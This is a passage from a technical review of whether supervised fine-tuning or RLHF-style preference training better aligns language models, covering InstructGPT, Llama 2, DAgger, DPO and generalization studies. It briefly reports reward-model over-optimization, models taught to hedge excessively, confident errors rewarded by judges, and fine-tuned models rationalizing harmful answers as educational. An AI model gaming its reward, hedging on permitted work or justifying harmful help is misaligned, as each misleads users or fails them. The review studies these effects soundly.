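The labellers were less reliable on this point than the argument implies. In one difficult case, a woman wrote about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, though she hadn't written that. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. The researchers picked this example to illustrate a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't typical, but it shows that people sometimes forgive an invented detail when the rest of the summary is better.

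Reinforcement learning seems to have mattered less than the reward model. The team also tried best-of-N sampling from the supervised model, and labellers thought the resulting summaries were about as good as PPO's at the same average reward. With an earlier reward model, a little optimization with PPO improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

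#### From Reddit to the news

A model that had only learned to please people reading Reddit summaries might be useless on other texts. The researchers therefore tried their Reddit-trained models on CNN/Daily Mail articles without any further training. Labellers gave these average scores from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
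| Base model with example summaries in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Feedback model, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised model, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| News sites' highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The four models in the table all have 6.7 billion parameters. SFT on Reddit summaries transferred poorly, and the model did slightly worse than a base model prompted with a few examples. The feedback model did nearly as well as a model trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long.

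The reward model transferred as well. Although it had never seen a comparison of news summaries, it agreed with a labeller on 66.5% of pairs, close to the 66.9% agreement between two labellers. It must therefore have learned something about summaries in general. This is probably the study's best support for the idea that comparisons teach a model how to judge outputs, whereas demonstrations teach it a habit of producing them. Still, the first three sentences of the article received the highest score, which suggests these labellers cared a lot about coverage and not much about brevity.

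### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to instructions of all kinds, and their study avoids the main weakness of the Reddit one. OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations, ranked the models' answers and judged the results. Because the demonstrators and judges came from the same team and worked closely with the same researchers, the demonstrators were trying to write what the judges wanted.

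The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers who had used earlier versions of the model. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, although pairs from the same ranking overlap a good deal. PPO then used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers and with no human answers or rankings.

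As expected, GPT-3 did worst, adding a prompt with well-chosen examples helped, SFT on the demonstrations helped more, and PPO on top of SFT did best.

InstructGPT's best-known result is that its 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The full-sized version beat GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. None of these figures isolates the effect of comparisons, because GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor RLHF. The relevant opponent is the study's baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which InstructGPT beat 73.4% of the time (±2 points). In the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score difference of about 1.

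InstructGPT did about as well against the SFT model as against GPT-3 with examples (71%, give or take 4), even though SFT was supposed to be the better model. This is a reason not to read too much into the exact figure. The margins of error overlap, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But pairwise win rates do not always fit on a single scale, and small differences between them may mean little.

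To check whether the model had learned only the tastes of 40 contractors, the team hired other labellers who had produced none of the training data. Their preferences were much the same. The team also trained reward models on data from four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on the first group to 69.6% on the second, so most of what a reward model learned from one group applied to another. However, the new labellers came from the same two suppliers and judged the same sort of prompt.

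The SFT model's predictions of held-out demonstrations began to get worse after one pass through the data, which is normally a reason to stop training. The team trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. LIMA's developers saw the same thing a year later with a different model.

Ouyang's comparison of SFT and RLHF is closer to a fair test than the Reddit one, but RLHF still had tens of thousands of extra prompts and a great deal of extra human work. It also used about twelve times as much computation (60 petaflop/s-days against 4.9), though both amounts were small compared with the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The SFT model also had some help from comparisons, because the team chose the final version by its reward-model score.

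RLHF also made some things worse. PPO reduced scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team had to mix in ordinary pretraining text to undo most of the damage. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the SFT model was the least toxic but also the least liked, perhaps because its answers were short or broken. Comparisons also teach a model whatever the judges reward. The team suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told labellers to reward humility.

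### Llama 2 and the limits of human writers

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) give the boldest version of this view in *LLAMA 2*, Meta's report on its 2023 models. They recall that many of them began the project preferring demonstrations because the signal is denser. A 200-token demonstration records hundreds of bits of information, because the writer could have used another word at almost every position, while a bare choice between two answers records at most one. The preference was therefore reasonable, but most of the bits in a demonstration are about wording, while the single bit from a comparison is about which answer is better.

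The team first ran SFT on public instruction data, then replaced millions of those examples with several thousand better ones from its own contractors and saw a clear improvement. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. By then the researchers had compared the contractors' answers with the SFT model's by hand on 180 examples, and were surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive. They shifted annotation effort towards comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091 of them, about 51 for each demonstration. For each comparison, a contractor wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose one and said how much better it was.

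They concluded more generally that a model trained on demonstrations learns all the variation among its writers, including the worst answers, and cannot do better than the best writers. They also argued that people differ less when they compare answers than when they write them, and that a model may produce answers that no annotator could have written but that an annotator can still recognise as good, much as people who can't paint can appreciate paintings. They even suggested that RLHF was the fundamental reason language models had come to write better than human annotators on some tasks.

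#### What Meta measured

Most of this is conjecture, and Touvron and colleagues present some of it that way. The check of 180 examples is an observation, but the report gives no score for it and does not describe blind judging. The check also doesn't show that the model had reached the limit set by its best writers. If SFT reproduces the writers' distribution, the model's answers should look about as good as theirs on average, which is what the team saw.

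The report contains some evidence that better demonstrations would still have helped. The researchers noticed that demonstrations from different suppliers could lead to markedly different models. Hiring better writers may therefore have been an alternative to switching to comparisons, though probably an expensive one.

The evidence for the claim about the worst answers is a chart of reward-model scores for successive versions of the chat model. Low-scoring answers gradually disappear from the SFT versions to the later RLHF versions. This fits the theory, but RLHF trains the chat model to score well on this kind of reward model, so the scores would probably have risen in any case. The team knew that its reward model might favour its own chat model and also used GPT-4 as a judge, which preferred the last version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. With people as judges, the largest model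 won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. These results show that the whole process produced a good model, but not how good a model the same effort on demonstrations would have produced.

A different measurement fits the theory better. The researchers gave several versions of the model ten creative prompts and ten factual ones, drew 25 answers to each, and measured how much the answers varied. As RLHF went on, answers to factual questions became more alike, but answers to requests such as "Write a poem" stayed nearly as varied as after SFT. The SFT loss has no term for whether variation is welcome. Judges may like either of two poems, but they should reject at least one of two different capitals given for the same country, and the model can learn this difference from their comparisons. Twenty prompts is a small sample, but the argument predicts this result, and a simple preference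 for long answers would not explain it.

#### Is judging easier?

None of the three teams tested the claim that judging is easier than writing. A direct test would have the same people write answers and compare answers, with an independent measure of how well they did each. The teams did measure how often judges agree, and agreement was moderate, given that guessing would produce 50%. In the Reddit study, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one common type of pair, and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

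Agreement depends heavily on how different the two answers are. Researchers in the Reddit study agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and about 95% when they had discussed the pairs first. Meta's reward model for helpfulness showed a similar pattern. The model picked the contractors' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. A comparison therefore provides much less information when both answers are good than when one is clearly worse.

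Comparisons seem well suited to getting rid of bad answers, but it is less clear that they can lead a model far beyond what its judges could write. That would require the judges to recognise excellence reliably when both answers are already decent. Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to be most useful where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time, but they also worried about tasks whose results people can't easily evaluate. On such a task, a confident mistake may look better than a correct answer, and comparisons would then teach the model to make that kind of mistake.

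### Whose judgment a comparison records

If comparisons carry extra information, it comes from the annotators who make them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence about something independent of the designers, such as whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Or they can have the authority to decide how the model should behave, as a representative sample of the public.

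The researchers checked the Reddit labellers' choices against their own and gave them feedback, so the labellers were mostly extending the researchers' judgment. Although the researchers knew what they wanted and could have demonstrated it, comparisons were still useful because the researchers could apply their standard case by case but could not fully state it. In their instructions, they listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, but admitted that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and that labellers would learn this from practice.

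Demonstrations can also express an unstated standard, but only a choice between an accurate, thin summary and a fuller, slightly wrong one shows how much accuracy the judge would give up for detail. Even then, the reward model learns a single compromise from all the annotators' choices. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its labellers, the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts, rather than human preferences in general. If annotators' authority were supposed to come from representing the public, a pool chosen for agreeing with the researchers would be the wrong one.

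Developers still train models on comparisons as well as demonstrations. Coyne, writing in 2026, describes RLHF as the dominant way to fit models to human preferences and says DPO and similar methods are growing in popularity. Lambert, writing the same year, sees a role for both SFT and RLHF, with SFT for format and RLHF for polish.

The judgments come less and less from people, though. In the preference pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the larger model's answer counted as the better one, so nobody had to compare the two. The value of such pairs can't come from people being better at judging than at writing, so at least part of what preference training adds must come from something else.

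## The view that what matters is feedback on the model's own outputs

The third view holds that SFT falls short mainly because the model learns to continue a demonstrator's text but must continue its own when used. Its mistakes may build up, or, as the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has argued, demonstrations may teach it to state things it doesn't know. On this view, RLHF helps because the model writes its own answers during training and gets feedback on them. Human preferences are one source of feedback, but a program that checks answers might work just as well.

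This view would explain why some preference training works without human judges, but it doesn't explain every case. The answer pairs used to train Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from other models, so they provided neither human comparisons nor feedback on the trained model's own outputs.

### Compounding error

The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a robot or a game player learns by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner's mistakes can compound because its actions affect the situations it meets next.

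Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that in the situations the expert gets into, the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$. The chance that it goes wrong at any point is then at most $T\epsilon$. After its first mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case everything it does from then on is wrong, which costs up to $T$. So

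$$\text{added cost} \leq T\epsilon \times T = T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the learner has at most a 10% chance of making an error and can lose at most 100, so the bound on its expected loss is 10.

Now suppose the learner has the same error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. It makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average. If each mistake adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the bound is $uT\epsilon$. When $u$ is 1, the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for pure imitation. When even the expert can't recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 10 again.

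These worst cases can happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. By his formula, a program that errs once in a thousand outputs when the previous output is correct will make about 4.7 errors in a sequence of 100 when it predicts from its own previous outputs.

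Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations. Then the learner attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner retrains on the original data plus these labels, and the cycle repeats. DAgger's guarantee includes an additional constant, so the figure of 0.1 describes a learner that already does well in the situations it reaches, and DAgger is not guaranteed to produce such a learner.

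In one test, a program learned to steer a kart around a track floating in space by copying a human player. More laps of demonstrations did not help, because the laps were similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program never fell off the track after 15 rounds of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, pure imitation often left Mario stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The test closest to language modelling was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess to help with the next. DAgger raised the share of letters read correctly only slightly, from 83.6% to 85.5%, probably because the previous guess was only a small part of the input.

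In DAgger, the expert supplies the right action, as in any demonstration, but in situations the learner has reached by itself. The method uses no comparisons, so if it were enough to close the gap between SFT and RLHF, the second view would be wrong about what comparisons contribute.

Language models may not have the problem DAgger solves. Unlike a drifting kart, which can steer back, a model can't delete a false date it has written. For this reason, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that learning to recover from mistakes explains the success of online training, unless the model can backtrack. Models that reason at length before answering can do so by writing that the last step was wrong and trying again. But SFT can also teach such corrections if the demonstrations include them.

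### The reply from theory

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for the way developers train these models. If the bound were tight, SFT would need many more demonstrations as answers got longer.

Their analysis uses the SFT loss, which pulls the model's distribution of whole answers towards the expert's. They therefore bound the chance that a run departs from the expert's behaviour anywhere. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, a run that goes wrong loses at most $R$, however early it does so. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the result is

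$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \leq \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the average reward for the expert $\pi^*$ or the learner $\hat{\pi}$, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound depends on the length of the task only through $R$. If the maximum reward per step is 1, then $R = T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

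A learner with a 10% chance of going wrong and 100 points to lose can still lose 10 points on average. But when Foster and colleagues' conditions hold, doubling the length of the task need not raise that 10%, even with the same number of demonstrations. They also prove that under these conditions, no method that queries the expert during training can improve on the bound in every case.

How far this applies to SFT depends on whether SFT meets the result's conditions. One condition is that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Human writers look things up and know things the model doesn't, so probably no setting of the model's parameters reproduces their policy. If the model can only approximate the expert, the error may again grow with length, depending on how one measures it. Another condition is that the learner uses the same parameters to choose the action at every step.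 Language models do this, but a learner with separate parameters for each step would still face the quadratic bound, and DAgger could help it.

The linear rate also requires a consistent expert, but people who write demonstrations are not consistent. For an expert who varies, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to $R\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $R = T$, an answer twice as long takes four times as many demonstrations to learn equally well. Querying the expert during training doesn't avoid this in the worst case.

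In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the learner and the expert were neural networks with the same architecture, so the first condition held by design. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow noticeably with task length. It did grow in a toy language task that required closing nested brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex network.

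They still expect feedback during training to help in practice, for reasons other than length. They construct an example in which the expert's first move is complicated and random, but recovering from a bad first move is easy. A learner with only demonstrations must master the first move, while one that gets corrections can ignore it and learn the recovery. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles writing, where there are many ways to open an answer and the choice rarely matters much.

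All of these results measure how far a learner falls short of its expert. But in the Reddit study, the models trained with feedback wrote better summaries than the people who had written the demonstrations. Reducing compounding error can't explain that, because removing every copying mistake would only have made the models as good as those people.

### Why online training beats training on the same comparisons

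Swamy and colleagues examine why online preference training, as in RLHF, generally works better than DPO. DPO trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons, while online training has a reward model score new answers from the language model. The advantage is puzzling because all the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, and generating more answers adds no human judgments. By the data-processing inequality, passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information but can't add any.

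Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two approaches have the same solution. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can express the same set of scoring rules.

They have a similar result for SFT. Suppose a developer raises the probability of each demonstration and lowers the probability of the model's own answers, on the theory that the demonstrations are better. In the simplest version of this idea, the second part contributes nothing on average, because

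$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The expected update is exactly the SFT update, so a model's own outputs are informative only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

To test whether the puzzle was real, Swamy and colleagues went back to the Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of small open models. They ran ordinary DPO on the human comparisons. For the online version, they kept the same loss, starting model and number of updates, but had the model write 25 summaries for each post. A reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked these summaries, and the top and bottom ones became the training pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap was about the same when both methods had only a fraction of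 the comparisons. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO, with no new human data. Both methods use comparisons, so we can't tell from these results how SFT would have done.

The evidence counted against several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result, though more samples should have helped if they made the search for a good model easier. Online training still helped when every training pair came from the SFT model, so the benefit was not simply that reward models can use more varied data. Reward models ranked new answers better than DPO-trained models did, but they were already better at ranking familiar ones, and that advantage also needed explaining.

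Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap. On many problems, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. For example, it is easier to check a finished Sudoku than to solve it. Similarly, a good reward model for summaries may be a fairly simple function, which a network can learn from limited data, while the policy that writes the best summaries is complicated. DPO has to search among all the policies the network can represent. Online training first finds a simple reward model and then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models, a much smaller set.

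The previous section's claim was that people find judging easier than writing. The claim here is about how much data a network needs, and it could hold even if a program did the judging. According to Swamy and colleagues, methods that derive a reward from demonstrations show a similar benefit.

They tested the explanation in three ways:

- They varied the size of the reward model. One much smaller than the language model was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries is indeed the simpler job.
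- They asked for summaries of only two words, where producing an answer should be about as simple as judging one. Online training then raised the win rate by only about 1 point.
- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human reference summary. A reward model can't predict this score well without something like a table of the references, and anyone with such a table could simply copy from it. Online training brought no improvement, although another pass of ordinary DPO did raise the score slightly.

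The two-word test is weak evidence, because a two-word summary also leaves almost no room for errors to compound. The ROUGE-L test is better, since those summaries were full length. If feedback on the model's own outputs were enough, it should have helped there too. But the reward model was probably bad at predicting ROUGE-L for new posts, so its feedback would have been poor. The simplest reading is that training on a model's own outputs helps when the feedback is accurate, and that it is often easier to train a model to judge outputs well than to write them well. On this reading, the third view is fairly close to the second.

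### Does SFT memorize?

If SFT models do badly when their own text becomes unlike their training data, they might also do badly when the task changes. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) by comparing SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling on summarization and instruction following. RLHF generalized better than SFT, especially when the test prompts were less like the training prompts, but its answers were considerably less varied, as the direction of its KL penalty would suggest. The lack of variety is a real drawback for someone who wants ten ideas for a story.

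Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) put the stronger claim in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. In the card game, for instance, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, then as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules, and SFT made it worse. The rewards came from a program that checked the answers, so the experiment didn't test feedback from human preferences. The result is consistent with the third view, that any reliable feedback is enough. They still found SFT useful as a first step, because it gave the model a stable output format that made reinforcement learning possible.

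Later work has found the same pattern. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, fine-tuned two base models from Alibaba's Qwen family for reasoning, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning on the same data. Reinforcement learning scored higher on all eight benchmarks for both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference on a set of 500 maths problems was small, 71.4% against 69.2%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, both methods lowered that model's original score of 77.6%, reinforcement learning to 76.1% and SFT to 30.1%.

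Shi and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations. SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the base model's features more gradually. Removing a small set of features hurt the reinforcement-learning models on a range of tasks, and boosting those features improved the base models. The comparison shows some of the ways the two kinds of training differ inside the model, but not whether better demonstrations would have avoided the damage.

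#### Longer training and better data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon or used poor data. They had Qwen3-32B write long worked solutions to maths problems, kept 20,480 that an automatic checker marked correct, and fine-tuned base models on them. After one pass through these solutions, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths, only a little better at some other tasks, and worse at following instructions. With more passes, its scores on several unrelated tests fell, then rose above the base model's. Its answers also became very long early in training and later got shorter.

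These are some of the scores for Qwen3-14B, in per cent:

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| About 20,000 checked maths solutions, one pass | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| About 2,500 checked maths solutions, eight passes | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| About 20,000 checked maths solutions, eight passes | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
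| Solutions to an arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |
| Lower-quality maths solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

The second and third rows used the same number of updates of the same size, so repeating a small set of solutions worked better than training once on eight times as many. InstructGPT's developers had also gotten better results from many passes. More surprisingly, worked solutions to an arithmetic game improved the model's science score by 9 points, so the model must have learned something about reasoning that wasn't specific to the game. Ren and colleagues think it learned habits such as checking a result and backtracking. If so, demonstrations can teach a model to recover from mistakes, provided they include mistakes and corrections.

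The results depended on the base model. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions without the reasoning. Fine-tuning also made the models less safe, because they sometimes generated reasoning that justified answering harmful requests, for example on the grounds that the purpose was educational. The table compares SFT only with the base model, so it shows that SFT can generalize, but not whether it generalizes as well as reinforcement learning.

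#### Matching the number of answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning and SFT directly in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, again using maths problems and an automatic checker. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well at maths but worse on the other tests. However, reinforcement learning used eight answers per problem, so it involved training on far more text.

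Hou and colleagues therefore gave SFT more answers. With as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, SFT nearly caught up on the other tests. When they also added about 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total from reinforcement learning, SFT did as well as reinforcement learning. Imitating wrong answers may help because a solution with the wrong result can still contain many correct steps. Hou and colleagues think scale helps because larger datasets include more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and these methods are useful elsewhere.

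The source of the answers also mattered. With one answer per problem, SFT generalized better on answers from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning than on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture of the two worked better still, and with the full 138,000 answers, 90% from the reinforcement-learning copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT beat reinforcement learning.

That result counts against the slogan but not the whole third view. Hou and colleagues could assemble their best dataset only because they had already run reinforcement learning. The answers also came mostly from a model closely related to the one being trained, so they were closer to the trained model's own outputs than most demonstrations are.

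Some of the benchmark scores in this debate are also hard to interpret. MMLU-Pro, one of Hou and colleagues' tests, is a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, so guessing should get about 10%. After SFT on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1%, compared with 9.2% for the base model and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. Ignorance alone is unlikely to explain a score so far below chance. The model probably often failed to give its answer in a format that could be scored. Part of what these studies call generalization may therefore be the ability to keep to an answer format, which LIMA's developers thought demonstrations taught best.

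All of these studies except Kirk and colleagues' are about reasoning, and most of the evidence comes from problems with checkable answers. Correct answers to maths problems can be identified almost perfectly with a checker, but a reward model trained on human preferences is an imperfect measure of essay quality. Findings that SFT can or can't catch up with reinforcement learning on maths may therefore not carry over to RLHF.

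### Training that is only partly supervised

Rejection sampling shows how blurred the line between SFT and reinforcement learning can be. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. The basic reinforcement-learning update, averaged over the model's own answers to a prompt, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = p(x)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \mid r = 1\right]$$

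where $p(x)$ is the share of the model's answers that are correct. The right-hand side is the SFT update on the model's correct answers, multiplied by $p(x)$. For any one prompt, then, fine-tuning on fresh correct answers starts off in the same direction as reinforcement learning. The two separate later, because the batch of answers goes stale and because most reinforcement-learning methods also push down the probability of wrong answers.

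Meta trained the early RLHF versions of its Llama 2 chat model with rejection sampling and without PPO. These versions were "supervised-only" in their loss, but they are not evidence that demonstrations are enough, because Meta used human comparisons to select the outputs they learned to imitate.

The phrase may also not fit some of the new results in favour of SFT. Ren and colleagues trained on another model's answers, using a checker to remove the wrong ones. Their models never received feedback on their own outputs, so the results count against the third view, but they don't show what people's unfiltered demonstrations could have achieved.

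On-policy distillation is the reverse case. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, for example by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

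where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. This is close to DAgger with a language model as the expert. If the student has made a mistake in the third line, it learns what the teacher would write after that mistake. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues set out the approach in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023).

The method can fairly be called supervised, because every token has a target and training needs no comparisons or reward model. However, it would be inaccurate to say the student is trained only on demonstrations, since the teacher never writes an answer for it to copy. It would be hard for people to replace the teacher, because they would have to say what should come next after every word the student wrote.

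If on-policy distillation matches RLHF but ordinary distillation from the same teacher does not, that is good evidence that the student needed feedback on its own text and did not need to learn from comparisons directly. If the teacher was trained with RLHF, it may still have needed comparisons.

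## Whether a preference between styles can be learned from demonstrations

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities which next words are better, while ordinary demonstrations contain only finished answers. A choice between two styles is a good test of what demonstrations leave out, because an answer's style can change while its facts stay the same.

Suppose every question has two possible answers that make the same points, one plain and one ornate. When readers see both, they choose the plain one 90% of the time, which in the Bradley–Terry formula is a score difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. But the people who write the demonstrations mostly write ornately, and only 20% of their answers are plain. With perfect training, the methods would give these results:

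| Method | Share of plain answers |
|---|---|
| SFT on all the demonstrations | 20% |
| The same model, always giving its likeliest answer | 0% |
| RLHF with $\beta = 1$ | 69% |
| RLHF with $\beta = 0.5$ | 95% |
| SFT on the plain demonstrations only | 100% |

After SFT, the odds of a plain answer are 1 to 4. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies these odds by $e^{\ln 9/\beta}$, so they become 9 to 4 when $\beta$ is 1 and 81 to 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5.

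The zero in the second row depends on each style having only one answer. Suppose instead that the ornate 80% is split evenly among 100 answers and the plain 20% among ten. Each ornate answer then has a probability of 0.8% and each plain one 2%, so the most likely answer is plain. Choosing the most likely answer therefore favours whichever style varies less, regardless of which style readers prefer.

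SFT does best in the last row, so it can teach a style. But whoever removed the ornate demonstrations already knew that readers prefer plain ones. LIMA's developers also chose a single style before training.

A curator with no opinion about style could show a reader each demonstration next to its counterpart in the other style, and keep the demonstration only if the reader chooses it. Out of 100 demonstrations, the curator keeps 18 plain ones and 8 ornate ones, and SFT on these gives 69% plain answers. If two readers must both approve, the curator keeps 16.2 plain and 0.8 ornate on average, and SFT gives 95% plain answers. These figures match those for RLHF because each reader's approval multiplies the odds of a plain answer by 9. In this example, then, SFT and RLHF benefit equally from the same judgments.

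A preference this simple also takes very few judgments to identify. If nine readers each compared one pair, a majority would favour the plain style about 99.9% of the time. The curator could then discard every ornate answer, and training a reward model would waste money. A reward model becomes useful when the preferred style depends on the task, as when readers want plain instructions for a medicine but an ornate wedding toast, and when length, lists, jokes and caveats also matter. A curator would then need a rule for every combination, whereas a reward model can learn from individual cases.

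### Why the ranking can't be read back from the data

Perhaps the readers' preference can be inferred from the demonstrations. Writers presumably try to write well, so the styles they use often are probably the ones they think are good.

One problem is that many different causes could produce the same 20% of plain answers. Writers may write ornately because their employer pays by the word, because their instructions included an ornate example, because plain writing takes longer, or because they misjudged their readers.

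A simple model of a writer makes the problem exact. Let $\pi_0$ be the distribution of answers that the writers would produce from habit alone, and let $r$ be how good they think each answer is. Suppose they are noisily rational, which means that they choose better answers more often but not always:

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

The number $\tau$ measures how noisy the writers' choices are. This is the solution to the RLHF problem with the writers' habits in place of the SFT model.

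The data show only $\pi_E$, in which the odds of a plain answer are 1 to 4, and these odds are consistent with opposite preferences. If the writers' habits favour neither style and $\tau$ is 1, the score difference is $\ln(1/4) = -1.39$, and the writers seem to prefer ornate answers. If habit alone would lead them to write plainly only once in 37 answers, the odds from habit are 1 to 36, and multiplying them by 9 also gives 1 to 4. In that case the writers have exactly the same preference as the readers, even though most of their answers are ornate.

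The same construction works for any reward $r$. Setting $\pi_0 \propto \pi_E\, e^{-r/\tau}$ makes the formula give back the observed demonstrations, so without some knowledge of the writers' habits, the demonstrations can't rule out any reward.

Ng and Russell described a version of this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. They noted that even if the expert always acts optimally, many rewards fit that behaviour, including a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviour is equally good. To choose among them, they favoured simple rewards that made the expert's actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This choice is reasonable, but it rests on the researchers' judgment and can't be confirmed from the expert's behaviour.

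Demonstrations also don't show how bad the alternatives are. In the example, nobody answers in rhyming verse or insults the user. Both have a frequency of zero, though readers would find verse odd and insults unacceptable. Comparisons can show which is worse if the pairs include such answers.

Frequency reveals the readers' preference only if the writers are noisily rational, have known habits and a known $\tau$, and want what the readers want. With neutral habits and $\tau = 1$, such writers would produce 90% plain answers, and SFT on their work would be enough to learn the preference. These conditions might roughly hold for an expert who writes for other experts and revises carefully, but they are less likely to hold for contractors who produce dozens of answers a day.

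RLHF makes a similar assumption, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats judges as noisily rational. But researchers decide which two answers a judge sees. Each answer appears once in the pair, so the judge's own writing habits don't affect which answers are available. Judges' other habits, such as favoring long answers, do end up in the reward.

### Whether a model's probabilities match readers' choices

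A supervised model gives higher probabilities to the answers people like only if those answers are also more frequent in the demonstrations. In the example, it gives every ornate answer 80% and every plain one 20%, so anyone who used its probabilities to predict readers' choices would be right 10% of the time.

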